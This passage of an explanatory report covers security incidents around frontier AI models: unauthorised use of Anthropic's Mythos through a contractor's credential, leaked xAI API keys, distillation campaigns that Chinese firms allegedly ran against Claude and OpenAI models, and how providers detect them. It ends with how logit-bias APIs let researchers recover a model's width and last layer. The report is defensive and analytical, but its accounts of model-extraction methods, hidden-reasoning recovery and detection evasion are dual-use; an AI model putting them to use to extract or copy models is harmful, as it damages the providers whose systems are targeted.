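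Details of that format had leaked in a breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train and evaluate AI models for several leading developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that programs use to send requests to different companies' models. A group called TeamPCP had compromised the tool, and another group, Lapsus$, used this to break into Mercor. The intruders allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, including job candidates' personal information. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor afterwards.

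That much data could hold the weights of several large models, but the information that mattered for Mythos was how Anthropic organised its service. The format alone would not have let anyone in, because the server would still have required a valid credential. The contractor's credential alone might not have been enough either, if its holder did not know where to find the model. A breach at one supplier made a credential from another part of the supply chain more useful, and Anthropic could not have prevented this by securing only its own machines.

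The published accounts do not make clear whether the contractor's permission covered Mythos. If it did not, Anthropic's server or the vendor's accepted a request that it should have refused. Shane Fry of the security company RunSafe, commenting as an outsider, took this view in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, saying that the users had reportedly only had to change a model name. If the contractor was allowed to evaluate Mythos, the server worked as intended and the failure was letting other people use the contractor's access. The group had to guess the model's location, which favours the first explanation, because a contractor assigned to test Mythos would presumably have known where it was.

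### What Bloomberg saw and what Anthropic confirmed

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model in April, but it cannot show when they first got in, how many of them there were or what they had asked the model before.

The only public source for those details is the anonymous one, who appears from Bloomberg's wording to be the contractor. The contractor would know how the group got in, but would also have reason to make its activities sound harmless. The source said that the group wanted to play with new models rather than cause damage. According to the source, it had sent Mythos no prompts about cybersecurity and had given it tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection. The source also claimed that the group could use a number of other unreleased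 Anthropic models. Anthropic could check most of these claims against its logs, but outsiders cannot.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos through one of its third-party vendor environments. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had so far detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems. Anthropic did not publicly confirm the number of users, the date of entry or the role of the Mercor data. No one reported that the model's weights had left the company.

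According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), the group still had access when Bloomberg published its article two weeks after the announcement. It is unclear when Anthropic shut the group out, though it would be surprising if the company had left a route open after a newspaper described it. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, which Harris (2026) still treated as open on May 27. On June 2 the company announced that about 150 more organisations would join the programme. Each must meet security requirements before it gets access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which does not mention the April incident. The requirement may be a response to the incident or an ordinary precaution for a larger programme.

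### The xAI keys of 2025

Twice in 2025, people accidentally published their keys to the private models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A member of xAI's technical staff put one in a public GitHub repository, where anyone could copy it and send requests under that person's identity. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed credentials, sent the employee an automated warning on March 2. The key still worked 59 days later, on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

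KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that xAI then told GitGuardian to submit the problem through xAI's bug bounty programme, a scheme for outsiders who report security flaws. The repository disappeared from GitHub a few hours later. Removing it did not disable the key, and xAI has not said when it revoked the key.

The key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, according to GitGuardian. They included unreleased versions of xAI's Grok and a model whose name referred to SpaceX. GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier thought xAI had fine-tuned some of them on data from Musk's other companies, SpaceX and Tesla. If so, someone with the key might have obtained some of that data as well as free use of the models, because a model can repeat parts of its training data in its answers. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys, who first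 publicised the exposure, warned that the models might reveal internal development work. He saw no sign that the key gave access to government or user data.

On July 13, Marko Elez published a script on GitHub that contained another xAI key. Elez worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and had previously worked for several of Musk's companies. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the next day that the key gave access to at least 52 models, one of them created four days before the exposure. The repository was removed shortly after Caturegli emailed Elez, but the key still worked when the article appeared. The count of 52 may include models that xAI had already released, so it can't be compared directly with the 60 private or fine-tuned models that GitGuardian counted in the spring.

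xAI has not explained why the mistake happened again. Caturegli blamed a "broken security culture". That's a broad conclusion to draw from two incidents seen from outside, but the incidents do have specific weaknesses in common. Each key opened dozens of models, and each went on working after the file containing it had disappeared. A key that expired after a day would have been worthless long before April 30, and a key limited to one model would have exposed only that model. Software that searches code for keys before an employee can publish it might have stopped both exposures, although Elez may have been working outside any system that xAI controlled.

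The July article says the person behind the earlier exposure was another DOGE employee, but the May article describes a member of xAI's technical staff. If both people worked for DOGE, xAI should ask why government employees held keys to its private models. If one was on xAI's own staff, the company also has to examine how its developers store keys.

The March 2 warning went only to the employee who had made the mistake, and that employee may have overlooked it or taken it for spam. The security team, which had the authority to act, heard nothing from GitGuardian for almost two months. A developer can shorten such delays by having warnings sent directly to its security staff and letting them revoke a key without the holder's agreement.

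### Plans and software, but no model

In March 2026 Anthropic twice exposed internal material without giving anyone access to a model. Outsiders first learned of Mythos from exposed draft announcements, less than two weeks before the company announced it. Then, on March 31, a security researcher found 513,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in a package that anyone could download. AI Productivity's *Congressman Presses Anthropic on Claude Code Source Leak and Safety Rollbacks* explains that Anthropic had mistakenly included a source map, a debugging file that links the compact program customers receive to the readable code it was built from.

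Two days later, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic about the leak and warned that the United States would sacrifice a national security advantage if someone replicated Claude (Axios, *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks*, 2026). The leaked code could help a competitor build a similar programming assistant, but it did not contain Claude's weights. Claude Code sends its requests to a model on a server, and a copy of the program needs a valid account to use that model.

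Such material can still help someone looking for a way in, as the Mercor data reportedly did. However, Bloomberg's source attributed the guess about Mythos's location to the Mercor breach, not to the documents or code that Anthropic had exposed in March.

### Exposure and actual use

| Case | Known duration | Who could use or read it | What they could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | At least 14 days, by the group's account | A handful of people, by the group's account | Use of Mythos and, allegedly, other unreleased models |
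| xAI key, spring 2025 | At least 59 days | Anyone who found the key | Use of at least 60 private or fine-tuned models |
| xAI key, July 2025 | At least a day | Anyone who found the key | Use of at least 52 models |
| Anthropic's draft documents, March 2026 | Unclear | Anyone who found the files | Plans, including the existence of Mythos |
| Claude Code source, March 2026 | Unclear | Anyone who downloaded the package | Source code of the programming assistant |

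The xAI key that GitGuardian found in the spring was open to far more people than Mythos was, and for about four times as long. But nobody has shown that an intruder used either xAI key, whereas the Discord group showed Bloomberg that it was using Mythos. The number of people who could have used a key is weak evidence of how many did. Only xAI has the logs needed to check whether strangers sent requests during the 59 days the spring key was open, and it did not respond to KrebsOnSecurity's questions.

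A few outsiders building websites with Mythos probably did little direct harm. But the same access could have helped a criminal find flaws in banks' or hospitals' software, and revoking it would not have stopped the criminal from using flaws the model had already found.

### Was unauthorised access to Mythos bound to happen?

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos. He argued that each additional person made it more likely that the model would reach someone who shouldn't have it.

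The more people a programme has, the more likely it is that at least one of them will let an outsider in. If each of n people independently has a probability p of doing so, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, a figure invented for illustration, the result is about 5 per cent for 50 people and 95 per cent for 3,000.

The developer can lower p, however. If better controls cut the risk per person to one in ten thousand, the probability for 3,000 people falls to 26 per cent. The reported facts also fit Lindner's argument poorly. By Bloomberg's account, the group used the access of a contractor who evaluated models, not that of one of the thousands of engineers at the partner companies. Anthropic would have needed evaluators even if it had given Mythos to no partners.

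Lindner went further and said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. A state intelligence service has more skill and money than hobbyists, but this group had a member with legitimate credentials, which a foreign service would first have to steal or recruit someone to provide. His claim is a reasonable warning, though it isn't evidence of a second intrusion.

Ordinary controls might have stopped the group. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the group's techniques as well known and urges closer scrutiny of AI vendors. If the contractor had no permission to use Mythos, checking every request against a list of approved accounts would have kept the group out even after it guessed the model's location. An alert for any account's first use of Mythos could also have exposed the group on April 7. Requesting only harmless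 websites may get past a filter that looks for hacking, but it doesn't hide the account being used.

If the contractor did have permission, Anthropic would have needed to tie the credential more closely to the person, for example by requiring each evaluator to use a separate key from an approved computer and ending their permission when the assignment ended. Such measures make it harder for evaluators to share access with friends and help identify anyone who does. They also slow down evaluators, whom developers often ask to test a model in the last few weeks before release.

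Good identity records also let a developer revoke some users' access without cutting off everyone else. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. It could not reliably verify users' nationalities in real time, according to Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, so it disabled both models worldwide. Meanwhile, Cisco and the security company Dragos kept their access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic could evidently switch off some models quickly and keep another running for named organisations, but it could not select individual users by nationality because it had never recorded it.

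When thousands of people have access to a model, some unauthorised use is likely sooner or later, but two weeks of regular use by a group that was never approved is unlikely. The hardest case to prevent is an approved user who lets a friend use an approved computer. The server receives a valid request from the expected account, and only the people in the room know who typed it.

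## Recognising the copying of a model through its outputs

A customer with a valid account can copy some of a model's abilities by saving its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. In the developer's log, the requests look like ordinary questions from an authorised account, and a single request rarely indicates how the customer will use the reply. The developer therefore has to look for patterns across thousands of requests, often from thousands of accounts.

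Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports no distillation attempts against the company's restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Restricting access probably helps, but a developer that wants millions of paying customers can't restrict it much.

### How answers become training data

A distiller collects the teacher model's replies to a set of tasks and discards the ones it doesn't want. If the tasks were to fix bugs in programs, for example, it can run the repaired programs to check that they work. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with a smaller OpenAI model. They further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples in two languages. The case comes from The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation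 of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

The student model then trains on the saved replies. At each point in a reply, training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual token more probable. If the prompt is x and the teacher's reply consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the student's probability and the sum runs over all T tokens. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.8, it adds only 0.22. After thousands of examples, the student also answers new questions of the same kind more as the teacher would.

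A student model learns more slowly from plain text than from logits. If an API returns the probabilities of "mat", "floor" and "roof" after "the cat sat on the", the student can learn all three from one example. If the API returns only the chosen word, and the true probability of "floor" is 24 per cent, an estimate based on a hundred responses will still typically be off by about four percentage points.

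The teacher can also grade the student's work. Suppose the student writes four solutions and the teacher gives them 2, 4, 5 and 9 out of ten. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores instead of example answers, then makes the student more likely to write solutions like the one that scored 9. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers in this way. A grade may be only one token long, so the amount of text a customer receives is a poor measure of what its student model can learn.

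Large distillers combine these methods. In a February 2026 letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI said that Chinese companies were using multi-stage pipelines that generate examples, clean them and train the student to prefer better answers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter.

### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

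Suppose a distiller asks a model how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. A student model trained on just the answer, 24, may learn little beyond that one fact. The reasoning trace might show that 360 is 2³ × 3² × 5, so a divisor can contain zero to three 2s, zero to two 3s and zero or one 5, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possibilities. After training on many such traces, the student can learn a method that works for other numbers.

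A trace may also contain failed attempts and the checks that exposed them, which a polished answer leaves out. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, this is why traces are especially valuable training data.

Developers therefore hide the full trace and show customers a summary at most. Hiding it is difficult because the model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation. Some services give the customer's program an encrypted copy to send back with the next request. In early July 2026, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They told the companies, and afterwards could no longer launch the same attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Their work helps confirm that the weakness existed, since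 most other evidence about it comes from the developers.

### What a distilled model inherits

Someone with a copy of the weights has the entire model, including abilities nobody has thought to test, while a distiller has a different model, the student, that imitates the teacher on the kinds of task in the examples. If none of the examples involves Finnish poetry, the student will probably write it about as well as it did before. The student also needs knowledge and capacity of its own, so the distiller must first pay to train a model or start from a published one. The Straits Times notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

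Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the examples contain little about either subject. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect is. The claim is plausible for hacking, because fixing a security flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first.

A model's safeguards are less likely to carry over when someone trains a new model on its outputs than when someone copies its weights. Copied weights still contain the refusals that the developer trained into the model, until someone removes them. A model trained on outputs learns to refuse only if its examples include refusals, and whoever trains it has good reason to discard those. Neither method copies the filters that run separately on the developer's servers.

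Training on a strong teacher's outputs does not guarantee a better student. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student worse, because the new examples interact badly with the student's other training data. A distiller therefore has to test which examples help.

### The campaigns that developers reported in 2026

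On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so such customers would have been breaking its rules whatever they used it for.

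Anthropic then made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators dated June 10. The company said operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

In September, Anthropic named seven companies and raised Alibaba's total to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so adding the June and September figures would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot for the same three months. Its other counts cover shorter periods: 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days, 3.4 million for Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in 17 days and 400,000 for the phone maker Xiaomi in 20 days. It gave no totals for MiniMax or SenseTime.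 According to Anthropic, SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models to collect conversations.

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If so, it obtained both realistic questions and good answers, while its customers unknowingly sent their data to a foreign company. One request that went through DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

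The US government supported the accusations on September 8. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not mentioned. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy for developing AI.

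The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. DeepSeek released later versions of V3, so the agencies may have combined several campaigns. Readers can't tell from the list as written which teacher contributed to which student.

They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026 and switched it off worldwide on June 12, after the government's order about foreign users. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Moonshot could have used Fable data in a late stage of K3's training, but it had only a few weeks to collect the data and train on it.

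On September 30, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that operators had tried to make its models reproduce their hidden reasoning, without breaking its encryption or entering a database. The activity began at a low volume on July 1. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI counted up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and later found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by July 28.

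OpenAI believes that people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of it, but isn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one group. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts succeeded or how many of the users were linked to Moonshot. Business Today says Moonshot may have used the results to develop Kimi K3. The dates make that unlikely, because the two busiest days came more than a week after K3's release. Anything the operators collected then could only have helped a later model or update.

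### Linking the accounts

A provider first tries to establish which accounts belong together. It can compare their payment methods, network addresses, request times and request metadata. In February, Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, apparently to spread the work among them.

Such links show that accounts are managed together, which is also normal for honest customers. A company may pay for 400 employees' accounts with one card and send all their requests through one office network. A reseller's accounts may also carry requests from several customers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider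 that correctly links a thousand accounts may therefore have found a reseller without knowing who its customers are.

### Comparing the prompts

The provider next looks for prompts built from the same template. It can compare two prompts by splitting each into overlapping sequences of, say, five words, then dividing the number of sequences they share by the number of distinct sequences across the two. If they share 40 of 50 distinct sequences, their similarity is 0.8. Prompts that differ only in the problem at the end will score highly, while prompts that two people write independently about the same subject usually won't.

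Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its conclusions. One such request would seem harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Businesses that build products on a model also use templates. An insurer might send the same 300 words of instructions with each of 100,000 claims. But the text that follows the insurer's template is about its own claims, while a distiller's tends to cover whatever is useful for training, such as programming problems with checkable answers. A school-testing company that uses Claude to mark essays would be harder to tell apart from a distiller, because its requests would look much like the grading requests that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

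Forwarded requests from real people are even harder to recognise. Their content has the variety and spelling mistakes of ordinary use because real users wrote them, so the provider must find the signs of distillation in how the requests reached its servers.

### Volume and timing

A large total can be spread across many accounts that were each lightly used. The table shows the average number of exchanges per account, which is the reported exchanges divided by the reported accounts. These averages are approximate where the reports give lower bounds or rounded figures.

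| Activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150, or 26 a day |
| Alibaba's busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 in one day |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56, or 6 a day |
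| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270, or 13 a day |
| OpenAI's case, July 24 and 25 | Up to 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 in two days |

On Alibaba's busiest day, the average account sent one request every 100 seconds, day and night, which is more than the average account in the February disclosure sent in total. A person typing into a chatbot couldn't keep that up, but a programming assistant can send hundreds of requests in a working day because each step of a task may need a separate request.

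A limit on requests per account would have completely missed the campaign against OpenAI, at the other end of the table. Four requests in two days is fewer than many people send in a morning. OpenAI could recognise the campaign only by noticing that thousands of users were sending the same unusual kind of request.

*Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists other signs that the three American agencies recommend watching for. These include use around the clock without the breaks a person would take, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, personal subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company, and sudden changes in the data that identify an account. Each of these has innocent causes too. For example, a hospital may process records overnight, and a company that has just switched from a competitor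 may use its full allowance on the first day.

Suppose the school-testing company from the earlier example pays for 400 accounts with one card and marks essays every night in June. Its activity would show linked accounts, repeated prompts, grading tasks, high volume and a sudden start. A provider that only counted warning signs would probably ban it. A provider that talked briefly with the company, read its contract and checked that the essays were real would clear it. Such checks are practical for a few hundred large customers, but much less so for tens of thousands of small accounts.

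### Attributing a campaign to an organisation

To name the company behind a group of accounts, the provider needs evidence linking them to people or organisations outside its own service. Anthropic says it traced some of the February accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched details in other requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other AI companies had seen some of the same operators on their own services.

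A match with a named employee is strong evidence that somebody at the company, or somebody using that person's details, sent the request. It doesn't prove that the company ordered the request. An engineer might use Claude privately to fix a program, despite the ban on Chinese customers. Anthropic's case is more convincing where many employees' accounts ran the same process for weeks, because few people would do that for private reasons.

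Timing can support an attribution but is weak evidence on its own. According to Anthropic, the timing of the MiniMax campaign matched MiniMax's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours, but an enthusiastic customer might also switch that quickly. Anthropic also had technical evidence against MiniMax and detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was allegedly training.

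Correctly identifying the company that queried a model does not prove that the company trained on the answers. A laboratory can send a model 150,000 questions just to evaluate it, by running a 15,000-question test ten times. The best evidence of purpose would be the company's own distillation software. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to start and monitor training runs. If that account is accurate, Anthropic could see from those requests what the collected answers were for.

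Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the underlying logs. Publishing them would expose customers' data and show distillers how to avoid detection, but without them the public has to take most of the attributions on trust. Reuters' review of Chinese documents is valuable because it doesn't depend on the developers. It found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material for training Qwen models. The paper shows that Alibaba researchers used the outputs of American models, but it doesn't establish that the 151 million exchanges took place.

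### Making the outputs harder to use

Banning accounts one by one achieves little. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. The company therefore tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts and act against them all together. It also asks some users to prove their identity and gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace.

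On October 12, Anthropic announced that newer measures had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99 per cent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens. Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that the measures include a two-stage classifier, a program that sorts requests into suspicious and acceptable ones. Persistent offenders face usage limits and have to pay even for blocked requests.

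The claimed fall is large, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers used to take 100 units of reasoning, all detected, and now take 5 that Anthropic detects and 20 that it doesn't. Anthropic would report a fall of 95 per cent when the true fall was 75 per cent. The figure also excludes final answers, which distillers can still collect, and conversations that they buy from other people. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes purchased conversation logs as a reason developers can't stop the practice entirely. The original customers may be legitimate, and the developer can't see the sale.

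Anthropic says its system has a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, meaning that it wrongly treats less than that share of legitimate use as distillation. The published descriptions don't specify whether the rate is measured by request, conversation or account, which matters a great deal to heavy customers. If each legitimate request independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of being blocked, a business that sent 1,000 a day would have a 63 per cent chance of losing at least one on any given day. If the same rate applied to accounts, 999 out of 1,000 such businesses would have no requests blocked.

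Anthropic also can't tell from the rate alone what share of the blocked requests came from distillers. Suppose one request in a thousand is an extraction attempt, and the classifier blocks 95 per cent of attempts and 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 attempts and 999 legitimate requests, so about half of the blocked requests would be legitimate. If one request in a hundred were an attempt, about 91 per cent of the blocked requests would be attempts. A provider should therefore be slower to ban a customer for one blocked request than for many, especially where distillation is rare.

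OpenAI tested its defences with an automated attacker that repeatedly tried to recover hidden reasoning from its models, adapting its methods as it went. According to OpenAI, the attacks succeeded on average 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. This is a better test of the safeguards than a count of detected theft, though OpenAI designed and ran it. One method can also work reliably even when the average success rate is low. Anthropic describes a laboratory that made more than 12,000 trial requests, most of which failed, and then reused the few successful methods in a larger campaign.

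These defences also inconvenience ordinary customers. Anthropic has changed how its API handles encrypted reasoning in long conversations, so some customers must update their software. Until they do, they can use a temporary setting, but it may significantly increase output tokens. Customers who see only a summary of the reasoning also find it harder to work out why the model made a mistake. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

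The American agencies go further. Help Net Security reports that they advise providers to give suspected distillers less detailed reasoning, or to switch them to a weaker model without telling them. This could spoil the training data before the distiller noticed. But it would harm an innocent customer more than an error message would, because the customer may rely on the poorer answers without knowing there is a reason to complain. Providers would do better to keep hidden changes for confirmed cases.

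Defences at one company can push distillers towards another company's models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected. The Information, a technology news site, has reported that distillers moved to GPT-6 Astra. This remains unverified, though it is consistent with Zhipu's behaviour and with the 54 per cent success rate in OpenAI's test.

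Providers have good reason to share what they find, because a campaign that splits its requests evenly among three companies may look unremarkable to each of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to exchange information about distillation, according to Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg. However, Anthropic believes that competition law makes this difficult.

### How much did distillation contribute to Chinese models?

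An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. The three agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected.

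The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and Z.ai did not immediately respond to those of October. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denied the agencies' allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". In talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

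Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects calls the number of exchanges a crude measure of impact, and published cases support this. The Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 examples were worth training on, and Stanford's Alpaca used 52,000, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have mattered. Many of Alibaba's 151 million, meanwhile, may have been duplicates, failures or requests for programming help. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal infrastructure as well as to generate training data.

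Critics also accuse the American developers of a double standard. Computer Weekly points out that many people have accused the same companies of training on others' work without permission. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, in one case for more than $3 billion, and the company is defending its training as fair use. American companies may also have trained on the outputs of Chinese models. According to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

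The double standard weakens the developers' moral case, but it has no bearing on whether anyone distilled Claude. The practices also differ, since published papers and openly available models involve no false identities, whereas Anthropic alleges that distillers used stolen payment cards and other people's accounts. Someone could reasonably think that training on a model's outputs should be allowed and still object to those methods.

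There is fairly strong evidence that several Chinese companies collected American models' outputs on a large scale. Two competing developers and three government agencies have described it, and Chinese researchers have published smaller examples. The evidence about how much the companies' models gained is much weaker. To measure the gain, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the collected outputs, and compare the results. Anthropic's experiments show what distillation can do for a model that Anthropic chose, but only Alibaba could run the comparison for Qwen, and only Moonshot could for Kimi. Outsiders can test whether a student's answers resemble its suspected teacher's, but they could not infer from a resemblance how capable the student would have been without the teacher.

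## Measuring what an API reveals about the model behind it

When an API returns probabilities along with a model's answers, outsiders can use those probabilities to distil the model and to work out facts about its weights. In 2024, researchers measured the width of private OpenAI models this way and recovered the last layer of two of them. A model's owner can use the same mathematics to recognise the model behind someone else's service.

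### Why logits carry information about the weights

The layers before the last one turn a prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector, where h is the model's hidden size, or width. The last layer is a matrix with one row of h weights for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the hidden vector by the corresponding weight in the token's row and adds up the results.

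Suppose a toy model has h = 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. If the hidden vector is (a, b), the logits are as follows.

| Token | Weights | Logit | Prompt 1: (1, 0) | Prompt 2: (0, 1) | Prompt 3: (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2, 0 | 2a | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| floor | 1, 1 | a + b | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| roof | 0, 1 | b | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| sofa | 1, −1 | a − b | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| lap | −1, 2 | −a + 2b | −1 | 2 | 1.0 |

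The logits for prompt 3 are 0.6 times those for prompt 1 plus 0.8 times those for prompt 2. Any other prompt also gives a weighted sum of the first two columns, because only a and b can vary. The five logits for each prompt are a point in five-dimensional space, and every point this model can produce lies on the same plane. Someone who sees the logits but not the weights can therefore discover that h is 2.

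A model with a hidden dimension of h = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 returns a list of 100,000 logits for each answer, but all the lists lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions. An outsider who collected 5,000 lists would find that only 4,096 were independent and the rest were weighted sums of those.

Rounding errors distort this count, so researchers compute singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop in their size. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on open models whose width they knew. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, they got 2,047. For the smallest GPT-2, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model actually uses only 757 of its dimensions.

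APIs normally return log-probabilities instead of logits. Since log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σ exp(zⱼ), the conversion subtracts the same number from every logit and leaves the differences between tokens unchanged. After prompt 1, "mat" scores 1 higher than "floor" on either scale.

### What researchers recovered in 2024

OpenAI's API returned only the five highest log-probabilities, and no commercial API returned all 100,000. But OpenAI's also offered a logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to a token's logit, which customers used for tasks such as blocking unwanted words. An outsider could use the same setting to lift an unlikely token into the top five and see its score. With enough requests, they could reconstruct the whole list.

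Carlini and colleagues measured the widths of five OpenAI models available on January 1, 2024, with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that every width they found was correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
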